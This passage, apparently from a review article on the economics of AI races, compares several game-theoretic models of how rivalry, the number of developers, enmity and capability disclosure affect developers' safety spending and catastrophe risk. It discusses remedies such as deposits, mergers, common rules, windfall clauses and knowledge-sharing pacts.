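Doubling D to 400 raises the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. Tan describes this as the suicide region growing with D. The same deployments happen when the catastrophe is worse, but more of them have a negative expected value. The probability of catastrophe still affects the decision to deploy, because a higher probability makes the prize less likely. Raising q from 20 to 60 percent doubles the lower threshold to 25.

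D affects the decision again if a player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, but then it gives the player a reason to go faster. If A estimates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from its own AI and a 30 percent chance from B's, deploying first reduces A's expected loss by 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so A wants to go first even if the prize is worthless. If each developer believes that its own AI is safer, both will reason this way, although at least one of them is wrong.

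### Which assumptions separate the two results

In all three models, the shared cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect the choice of a player whose rival is certain to build. In the table above, −qD appears in both of A's payoffs when B builds, so it cancels, as the cost does in Tan's model. The shared cost c also cancels in Abraham and colleagues' model when the other country accelerates. The models differ on whether waiting can leave the world without the dangerous AI. Tan compares going first with going second, so somebody always deploys it, while the other two models allow both sides to hold back.

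The two results largely cover the same cases. If deployment costs nothing, Tan's upper threshold is qD/(1 − q), and a prize W below it is equivalent to a chance of catastrophe q above W/(W + D). His suicide region is then exactly the range in which the other game is a Stag Hunt, except that Tan's model leaves the players in the bad equilibrium and removes the good one.

Tan's defence is that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, when they can still choose to cooperate, while his own players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. That may fit the last weeks of a close race, but it fits less well when the nearest rival is years behind. And because Tan assumes that the rival won't hold back, his model can't show that restraint is impossible. In his comparison with nuclear weapons, he sets the payoff from waiting to zero, because a country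 that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, and the threshold for attacking then rises with D. If the payoff from waiting were also zero for AI, a larger catastrophe would deter deployment too.

Gan's model falls between these cases. The important difference among them is how much one developer's restraint lowers the total risk. In Tan's model, restraint doesn't lower it at all, because the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. In Gan's model, restraint removes the hazard from one of N developers. In the Stag Hunt, it removes all of the risk if the rival also holds back, but none if the rival builds.

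The cancellation also requires that a second dangerous AI add no risk beyond that of the first. If the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe too, holding back would reduce the risk even against a rival that builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, in an author comment, that both sides holding back would then be the only equilibrium when the chance of catastrophe is high enough. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety, but he compares the two players' payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. His comparison therefore leaves out the option of a delay that would make both players safer.

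The two views lead to different predictions about a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects such a warning to fail because the winner would still take everything. In the Stag Hunt model, the accident could make an agreement possible if it raised both sides' estimates of the danger above the limit. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separates the claim that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest from the question of whether the conditions for it hold today.

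### Making developers pay in advance

A loss that falls only on the player that deploys doesn't cancel out, and Tan proposes creating one by having developers hand over a deposit before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The money would be collected in advance because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

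Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, the combined loss of the two players (400 when D is 200), to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for both of them together. He acknowledges that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he sees the calculation as a practical target only for disasters that society would survive. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for deployment.

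His formula may overstate the amount. In the formula, the developer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens with probability q, while under his proposal anyone who deploys without a certificate loses the deposit. Because that penalty is certain, it can be smaller. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a deposit of 80 would raise the threshold as much as a liability of 400 that the developer pays only when something goes wrong. This assumes that the certifier can tell which systems are dangerous. It also leaves the prize in place, and Tan warns that a player who expects to lose everything by coming second may decide that winning is worth forfeiting the deposit.

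## How the number of competitors changes safety spending

Adding competitors usually raises the risk in race models. The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had a few exceptions, all in cases where the risk was already low. Three papers from 2026 also find that rivalry makes developers hurry, but each gives a different reason. The reason affects whether mergers, limits on computing power or a public project would help.

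### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety.

If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so the industry spends less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. The case is different when a newcomer brings its own chips and money, because the industry's total resources then grow too.

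Each extra firm also lowers the expected value of reaching AGI for the firms trying to build it. Beyond a critical number of firms, that value is negative, but they race anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe causes every firm a loss of 1,000. If two firms keep the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, winning is worth 98 − 20 = 78. If ten firms cut safety until the chance is 20 percent, winning is worth 80 − 200 = −120. But losing to an equally careless rival is worth −200, so each firm still prefers to win.

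Wioletta Dziuda, who wrote the paper with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mattias Polborn, gives the same reason in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it races, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. This resembles Tan's suicide region, in which players deploy a dangerous AI because they expect a rival to deploy one otherwise. Here, whether firms end up in that position depends on how many firms there are.

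Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources also make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more likely to if there are more firms than that.

One possible explanation is that a firm that doesn't reach AGI this month is still in the race next month. Extra resources for everyone bring the end of the race closer. If AGI is a good prospect on average, an earlier end makes staying in the race more valuable, so a firm has less reason to sacrifice safety for an immediate win. If AGI is a bad prospect on average, an earlier end makes staying in the race less valuable, so a firm has more reason to try to finish first.

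### Developers that bring their own computing power

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, so it takes none from the others. Safety research gets a fixed share, so extra rivals can only make each developer move computing power from serving customers to capability research. Faster capability progress then leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

The number of developers, N, appears in both terms of the condition for slowing down, V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π. When a fourth developer joins three others, each counts only a quarter of the hazard it adds instead of a third, which raises the first term. Each also has one more rival from which it could win the prize. The prize's share of the industry's value, π, falls because the newcomer brings a business of its own, but N − 1 grows fast enough that the second term still rises. With a prize worth three times one developer's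 business, as in Gan's example, π is 3/(3 + N).

| Developers | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The risk stops rising at four developers only because research spending has reached its limit. Developers already spend just 5 percent on safety, and they can't move any more of that into research when a fifth developer joins.

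With only one developer (N = 1), the condition becomes V = r, the same as under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while going from two to one lowers it by 47. Most of the benefit of having fewer developers therefore comes from the last merger, which creates a monopoly.

These results assume that the hazard from each developer shrinks as others join, so that five developers are together no more dangerous than two working at the same speed. Gan uses this assumption to isolate how rivalry changes behavior, not to estimate how much danger another developer would add.

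In a second version, each developer's hazard stays the same when others join, so a newcomer adds danger even if nobody changes speed. Each developer still takes into account a third of the hazard it adds, however many rivals it has, so the hazard externality no longer grows. Competitive pressure is greatest with three developers. With more than three, each is so unlikely to win that a month's lead adds proportionally less to its expected payoff. Gan's formula gives thresholds of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five developers, so each of five would do somewhat less research than each of three.

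Total risk still rises with each added developer in Gan's calculations, which go up to five. Beyond three, each developer slows its research slightly, but the extra projects add more risk than this removes. Five developers would be no more dangerous than three only if each lowered its hazard by 40 percent, and the small cut in research lowers it by much less.

### Deploying early or waiting for a rival to try

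Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when two firms release their systems and leave out safety spending. They compare what the firms do as rivals with what would maximize their joint profit, which is also what a merged company would choose.

Each firm's system is unsafe with some probability. The firm can deploy it in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide whether to deploy in the second. Tests never reject a safe system but may miss an unsafe one. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm with an unsafe system withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. The two systems may share flaws, since many AI systems build on a small number of similar models.

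Suppose the market is worth 100 in each period, an unsafe system costs its owner 100, and each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. Tests are perfect, and a firm that enters first keeps 80 percent of the market. With these invented numbers, the formulas in Choi and colleagues give the following expected profits for one firm.

| | Risks are independent | Both systems are safe or both are unsafe |
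|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| Both deploy early | 29.9 | 17.5 |
| The firm deploys early and its rival waits | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| The firm waits and its rival deploys early | 28.8 | 9.0 |

A merged company would wait whether the systems are identical or have independent risks, because deploying an untested system loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55). If two firms compete and the risks are independent, each prefers to wait when its rival waits and to deploy early when its rival does, so both waiting and both deploying early are equilibria. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse equilibrium, in which both deploy early, to the fear of missing out. If the systems are identical, each firm does better by deploying early whatever its rival does, so both deploy early and each gets 17.5 instead of the 22.5 it would get if both waited.

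Similar systems make early deployment more attractive because a head start helps only if both systems turn out to be safe. If one is unsafe, its owner leaves the market and the other firm gets all of it anyway. When the risks are independent, both systems are safe about 20 percent of the time, so the head start is worth about 6. When the systems are identical, both are safe about 45 percent of the time, so it is worth about 13.5. If the rival waits, deploying early is the best response when the head start is worth more than the first-period loss of 10. If the rival also deploys early, the firms share the loss, so a head start worth more than 5 is enough.

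With less reliable tests, firms may instead wait longer than is best for their joint profit. Suppose the systems are identical and 59 percent likely to be unsafe, tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm to enter keeps 60 percent of the market. Each firm expects a profit of 11.5 if both deploy early and 9.9 if both wait. But a firm that waits while its rival deploys early expects 16.4, because it learns from the rival's experience whether its own system is safe. A firm that goes first alone expects only 6.6. Both therefore wait, although each would earn more if both deployed early.

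This result depends on the failure being survivable and costing the waiting firm nothing. It might apply to a faulty chatbot or medical system, but a firm can't learn from a rival's mistake that causes a permanent loss of control. Too much waiting may also hurt only the firms. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if nobody deploys early.

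Very high risk can also end the race in this model. If the two periods count equally and liability equals the profit from a safe system, neither rivals nor a merged company deploys early once the chance that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73 percent.

### Fewer developers as a remedy

A merger can slow the race in each of these models, but for different reasons. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a merger would move resources back to safety. In Gan's model, developers would spend the same share on safety but have more time to learn from it. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the firms would no longer deploy early just to get ahead of each other. But a merged company may deploy sooner if each rival would otherwise have waited for the other to go first.

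In Gan's calibration, having two developers instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Keeping all three but making each spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, rather than 5 percent, lowers the chance to about 54 percent. The larger safety budget doesn't help more because developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research.

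Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, commitments by firms and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some environments. Limits on computing power can reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it once there are few enough firms, so a limit that helped before a series of mergers might do harm afterwards. In the article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

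A public project adds a competitor, but it can lower the risk if it puts safety before speed, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. This works only if the government keeps the project cautious when a private firm pulls ahead.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm convincingly commits to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the number of developers and the size of the prize. When N developers are level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one developer's business. If it is worth less, they speed up. Any prize is large enough with two developers, but the threshold is 3 times one developer's business with three developers, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five.

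The case against mergers is that they give fewer companies control over a very powerful technology and weaken the competition that keeps prices down and products improving. Choi and colleagues cite a warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that if hospitals, banks and governments all rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. Gan's model has no prices, and in the main model by Choi and colleagues rivals share the market without competing on price, so neither model can be used to weigh a slower race against the harms of a monopoly. This is a serious gap because most of the safety benefit in Gan's numbers comes from a monopoly. Merging one country's developers would also leave foreign rivals in the race.

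A rule shared by all the companies avoids part of this problem. In Gan's calibration, it lowers the risk as much as a monopoly would, while three separate companies still serve customers. Competition law may be an obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to limit their research. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on research speed and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting the research and safety agreements from the law would be harmless.

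Developers would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would account for all the hazard its own research adds. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Choi and colleagues recommend policies that could bring in more competitors. They want governments to support open AI models, which would make it harder for the first company to keep its lead, and to give academic researchers more computing power and data so that AI systems become less alike. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. This result conflicts less with the recommendations if the newcomers are universities studying different methods, because they need not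 be racing to build AGI. Choi and colleagues also doubt that governments can change these conditions enough, because fear of missing out makes firms deploy early in many more situations. They think direct rules based on risk assessments, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified in such cases.

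## How capability gaps and hostility change safety spending

When one developer is ahead of another, the leader can take precautions and still finish first, while the laggard will probably lose if it is careful and so risks little by cutting safety. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the laggard never wins, so its carelessness causes no accidents. If laggards sometimes win, a wider gap can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

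### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that must decide when to deploy a technology they don't yet know how to make safe. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and, in each period, some chance of moving up a level. At level 3 it can deploy without danger and win. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At level 2 it can also deploy the weaker, level 1 version, which it now understands better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if its rival wins, where e is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1.

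In one of their charts, Stafford and colleagues assume that a state has a 1 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and both can deploy the weaker version. Each attempt by the laggard has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 percent chance of winning. For the leader, the chances are 1 percent and 13 percent. If neither happens, the race continues. The chances of winning are one choice from the range in the chart, and the model's rules determine the chances of the other outcomes.

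| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk of disaster with one state ahead | Risk of disaster with both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits, and so does the leader | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits until it catches up | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys at once | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits has a 91 percent chance of losing to the leader, and its expected payoff is −0.88. If it deploys and its attempt ends the race, the result is a disaster 11 times out of 14 and a victory the other 3 times, for an average payoff of −0.79. Deploying is therefore the better choice, despite the high risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the expected payoff from waiting rises to −0.52, so the laggard waits. The laggard switches from waiting to deploying at an enmity of about 0.79.

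A state that catches up can deploy the same weaker version with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent, and it no longer expects to lose. This is why the last row is much safer when the states are level. At moderate enmity, being level is slightly more dangerous than having a leader, because both states then deploy.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on its ability as well as its hostility. If the weaker version is less effective, so that an attempt has a 1 percent chance of winning for the laggard and 11 percent for the leader, the laggard gambles only if its enmity is above about 0.94. If it has almost no chance of winning, it waits no matter how hostile it is. The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile and not too far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also links falling behind to unsafe choices.

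Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can raise the risk of disaster when enmity is low. In another of their charts, enmity is 0.3, states learn much faster, and deployments are more likely to succeed. If a state's most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if they draw level. The risk over the whole race is then about 4 percent. If research cuts the 25 percent chance to 15 percent, both states immediately deploy their most powerful version, and the overall risk rises to about 16 percent. Further safety improvements lower the risk because the states are already deploying. Hostile states are more likely to deploy dangerous versions anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to help.

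Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could in principle make a race safer by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution against relying on either option, because helping a weak laggard might only make it capable enough to gamble. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying.

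### Paying a laggard with knowledge

A leader might also persuade the laggard to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), also a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

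In the model, ordinary AI discoveries bring immediate benefits, and any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard pauses its research and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and they compete again.

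The laggard gets new technology without paying for research but gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. The leader is certain to win and avoids the accidents the laggard would have caused, but loses part of its advantage in ordinary AI. In one numerical example, the pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, and when the gap is three or more, the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing.

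In that case, losing the race costs a state four times as much per period as winning gains it. When Stafford and Trager lower the cost of losing to equal the gain from winning, the laggard would accept the pact however large the gap, but the leader would always break it. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier by giving the leader a reason to share. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race without a pact.

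Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail even where sharing knowledge works. The leader's advantage grows while it pays, until it can stop paying without fear that the laggard will return to the race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can hold despite some secrecy. For instance, a laggard that could do research in secret may still choose not to if transformative AI is probably far away and accidents would do a lot of damage.

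Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave them bargaining power. The evidence on whether the exchange works is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite research linking civilian nuclear assistance to a higher chance that a country pursues weapons, and other findings that joining the treaty lowers that chance.

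A similar pact for AI would have to separate the technology the leader shares from the technology the laggard gives up. This may be harder than separating nuclear reactors from bombs, because the same general-purpose AI model can serve customers and speed up AI research.

### What enmity stands for

A developer's enmity is what it loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a catastrophe, with both losses measured against winning safely itself. A company can have high enmity without disliking anyone. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if it won safely, 40 if a rival did, and 0 after a catastrophe. Its enmity is 60/100, or 0.6. If its managers also count their own lives and value a catastrophe at −900, its enmity is 60/1,000, or 0.06. Enmity therefore falls when a developer would lose less from a rival's win, or when it takes more of the harm from a catastrophe into account.

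For governments, losing the race mainly threatens security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Stafford and colleagues write that Britain would be unlikely to cut back on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. A developer may also fear that a rival would use a powerful AI, even one that worked as intended, to impose values the developer finds abhorrent.

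These causes call for different remedies. Sharing profits could reassure a company but would do little for a government that fears military defeat. That government would need security guarantees, institutions that build trust, or some other way to protect itself without winning the race. Disagreement about values is probably the hardest to deal with, because a developer that objects to what its rival would do with AI won't be satisfied by a share of the profits.

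### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack extend the 2013 model by having every company pledge to donate a share t of the prize. The variable d measures how much the companies dislike the donations, on the same scale as enmity. At 0 a donation is as good as winning the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a catastrophe.

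The pledge makes winning less valuable and losing less costly, since the donated part of the prize is worth the same to a company whoever wins. Enmity falls from e to

e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

With public capabilities and a gap of Δ, the leader's safety is Δ/e without a pledge. With one, it becomes

s = Δ(1 − td)/(e(1 − t)),

or 1 if that is more than 1. The smaller prize doesn't make the winner less careful, because it lowers the value of every safe outcome in the same proportion.

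For example, with a gap of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and a d of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.3 without a pledge, so the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent. If the companies pledge half the prize, safety rises to 0.54, and if they pledge about 74 percent, it reaches 1. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.3 to 0.85, even though the leader gives away most of the prize, because the prize is certain to survive.

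If the companies consider the donations as bad as a catastrophe (d = 1), the two factors in the formula cancel and the pledge has no effect. If d is 0.9, a large enough pledge could still bring complete safety, but the leader would be worse off, so it wouldn't sign. In this example, the leader gains from a pledge only if d is below about 0.77. A leader whose gap is at least as large as its enmity is already completely safe, so it would only lose part of the prize by pledging.

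Companies could also sign before they know who is ahead. They would then have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee complete safety, since the race might turn out to be very close. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, they would still benefit from signing as long as d is no more than about 0.4.

The bigger problem is enforcement. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would stop it. They also note that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. If rivals expect this, the promise won't make them less afraid of losing. The formula also assumes that a company can divide the prize and give it away, which is more realistic for profits than for military power.

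### Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

One argument for racing is that a responsible developer can build a lead now and use it later to slow down and make its AI safe. The leader in the 2013 model uses its lead this way when capabilities are public, but a small lead allows little safety.

A leader may be less willing to slow down when luck also affects who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two countries that each choose between racing, with a 15 percent chance that the winner causes a catastrophe, and pausing for maximum safety. A country that races gains 0.15 in capability over one that pauses. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the winner takes everything, and luck has a small effect (σ = 0.1), the formulas give three outcomes, depending on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is.

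- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses but the laggard races.
- Above 3.6 times, both pause.

In the middle range, the leader still wins 62 percent of the time. Its restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent, but the remaining risk depends on the laggard.

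In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In their low-enmity chart, the leader waits only when it expects that both states would be cautious if the laggard caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses when the danger is high enough, but only after going some distance beyond what safety research can handle.

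A lead that a developer gains by racing may also be less useful than one it already had. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and makes developers less able to hold back. Much of that research consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, and the results help only if a developer can delay a system that fails. A lead provides time for a delay, but the developer must also be willing to stop and able to solve the problem before its rivals catch up.

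## What happens when developers know how far along their rivals are

Developers need to know where they stand before a leader can use its lead to work on safety or a laggard has reason to gamble on catching up. In the 2013 model, letting teams see each other's capabilities often raised the risk. In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing for a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI, and show that this result depends on how much a small lead is worth.

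### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Capability, safety and enmity work as they do in the 2013 model, and a state's score k is still its capability minus its safety level. But the higher score no longer wins for certain. State A beats state B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B))),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5, 73 percent when m is 10, and over 99 percent when m is 50. A second number, γ, is the weight of the winner's precautions in overall safety, and the loser's precautions have the remaining weight, 1 − γ. The 2013 model is the special case in which m is infinite and γ is 1.

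Suppose γ is 1 and two states know that they are exactly level. In the 2013 model, each would keep undercutting the other until neither took any precautions. Here, a tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is enmity, and the cut costs ε/2 because the state would have won half the time anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

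s = 2/(em),

or 1 if that is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. Below an m of about 2.2, both are completely safe.

Luck also lowers the risk when states know nothing about anyone's capability. For the pair with µ = 1.5 and full enmity, the 2013 formula gave a 25 percent risk. The risk falls to 17 percent at a decisiveness of 10 and 8 percent at 5, and it disappears below about 3.7.

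*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same kind of contest, with σ in place of 1/m, and finds that moderate uncertainty leaves more room for a pause. If two countries are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, both countries pausing becomes an equilibrium once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and the only equilibrium at about 8.9 times. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

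### Two effects of revealing capabilities

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the leader can be careful without losing the race, or that they are close, in which case both cut safety. The model's equations give the following risks of disaster for two states that know the gap between them and have an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
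|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| Infinite | 100% | 44% | 0% |

At a decisiveness of 5 and a gap of 1, the leader takes full precautions. The laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.34, but it wins 16 percent of the time. At a decisiveness of 2, learning that they are evenly matched does not lead states to cut safety, because they would gain too little from doing so.

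If each state knows only its own capability, it can't respond to how far ahead or behind it is. This secrecy can help, because a strong state may be careful even when its rival is close behind. But a weak state may take risks without knowing that its rival is too far ahead to catch, or is just as weak.

Which of these matters more depends on decisiveness, m. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

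The ranking changes because, as luck becomes more important, the risk falls faster when capabilities are public than when they are private. If the higher score always wins and capabilities are public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so the two scores are almost equal. Adding even a little luck then makes both states almost equally likely to win. Cutting safety becomes much less useful, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the stronger state usually wins by a clear margin, so a little luck seldom changes the result and barely affects the states' incentives.

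The case for secrecy is weaker than a single switching point suggests. With the same µ and enmity but infinite decisiveness, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for both public and private information, so the two are again almost equally dangerous. Secrecy has a large advantage only when capability varies more, as in the earlier figures for µ = 4.

Luck doesn't change the earlier result that states are safest when they don't even know their own capability. That result is hard to use as policy, since no one can easily keep a developer from learning what its own systems can do.

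### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The boast, which nobody could check, made the race worse, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented it.

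Learning of a rival's progress can also intensify a race, as it did after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority while he underestimated Soviet progress. He made it urgent once the Soviet lead was public and small enough to close, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

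These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, since they mostly show how hard states raced and provide little evidence about whether the racing caused accidents. South Africa is also an odd example of a close race, because its main opponents included two superpowers that were far ahead of it.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It greatly increased its spending and later carried out the first test, although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this change in American behavior to growing certainty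 about the technology. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have been enough reason to hurry.

### When the loser's carelessness also counts

As the earlier example with equal weights showed, states become less careful when the loser's precautions also count (γ below 1), because part of their effort then protects a rival's victory. They value that victory at only 1 − e, so for states that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level is multiplied by

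γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e),

unless they would be completely safe anyway. The same factor applies to two states that know they are level. With an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 5, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's cuts each state's safety level from 0.44 to 0.24. The risk rises from 56 to 76 percent. With an enmity of 0.2, the factor is 0.9, so free-riding is mainly a problem between hostile rivals.

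If losers can also cause disasters and capabilities are private, a weak state has a new reason to be careful, since its mistakes matter even if it loses. But stronger states become less careful, and they win more often, so the overall risk still goes up. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that policymakers should in this case pay more attention to the most capable developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

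### What this means for disclosure

The model suggests that AI developers usually make a race safer by disclosing their internal capabilities, unless small leads decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. This fits a race in which luck matters, but also one in which companies have other reasons to invest in safety. Fudenberg and Koh give a separate argument for disclosure, that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

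Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high near the end of the race, so a disclosure rule that helps for years might become dangerous when developers are level and close to the goal. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can raise the risk, because developers invest less in safety if they believe a small lead will win.

In the model, both states know how decisive the race is, and neither chooses what to reveal. A real developer might disclose its capabilities only when it is far enough ahead to discourage its rivals, or use spies to learn about their capabilities. It might also cut safety because it believed that its rival considered small leads decisive, even if it disagreed with that view. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

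### Publishing the findings themselves

Developers could also go further and publish the research behind their capabilities. This changes the race itself, because rivals can use a finding as well as learn how far along the developer that published it is. Gan's earlier result, that immediate publication would slow developers to the pace of a common rule, comes from an ideal case in which every finding reaches all N developers at once. They therefore share one frontier, which advances according to their average research share.

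This removes the contest, because any extra research by one developer brings everyone's finish forward by the same amount. Each developer wins the prize with probability 1/N whatever it does.

It also removes the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a developer that delays its own finish by a month bears the whole cost of waiting, r, but removes only V/N from the industry's hazard, where V is the value of a month. On a shared frontier, the same cut in research delays everyone by only about 1/N of a month. The developer's cost of waiting is then r/N, and the industry's hazard falls by V/N, so the two are in the same proportion as for the industry as a whole. Each developer's payoff is exactly 1/N of the total, so the pace that is best for one is best for all of them. Gan's Proposition 3 states the result: developers stop slowing down where

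V = r,

as they would under a common rule.

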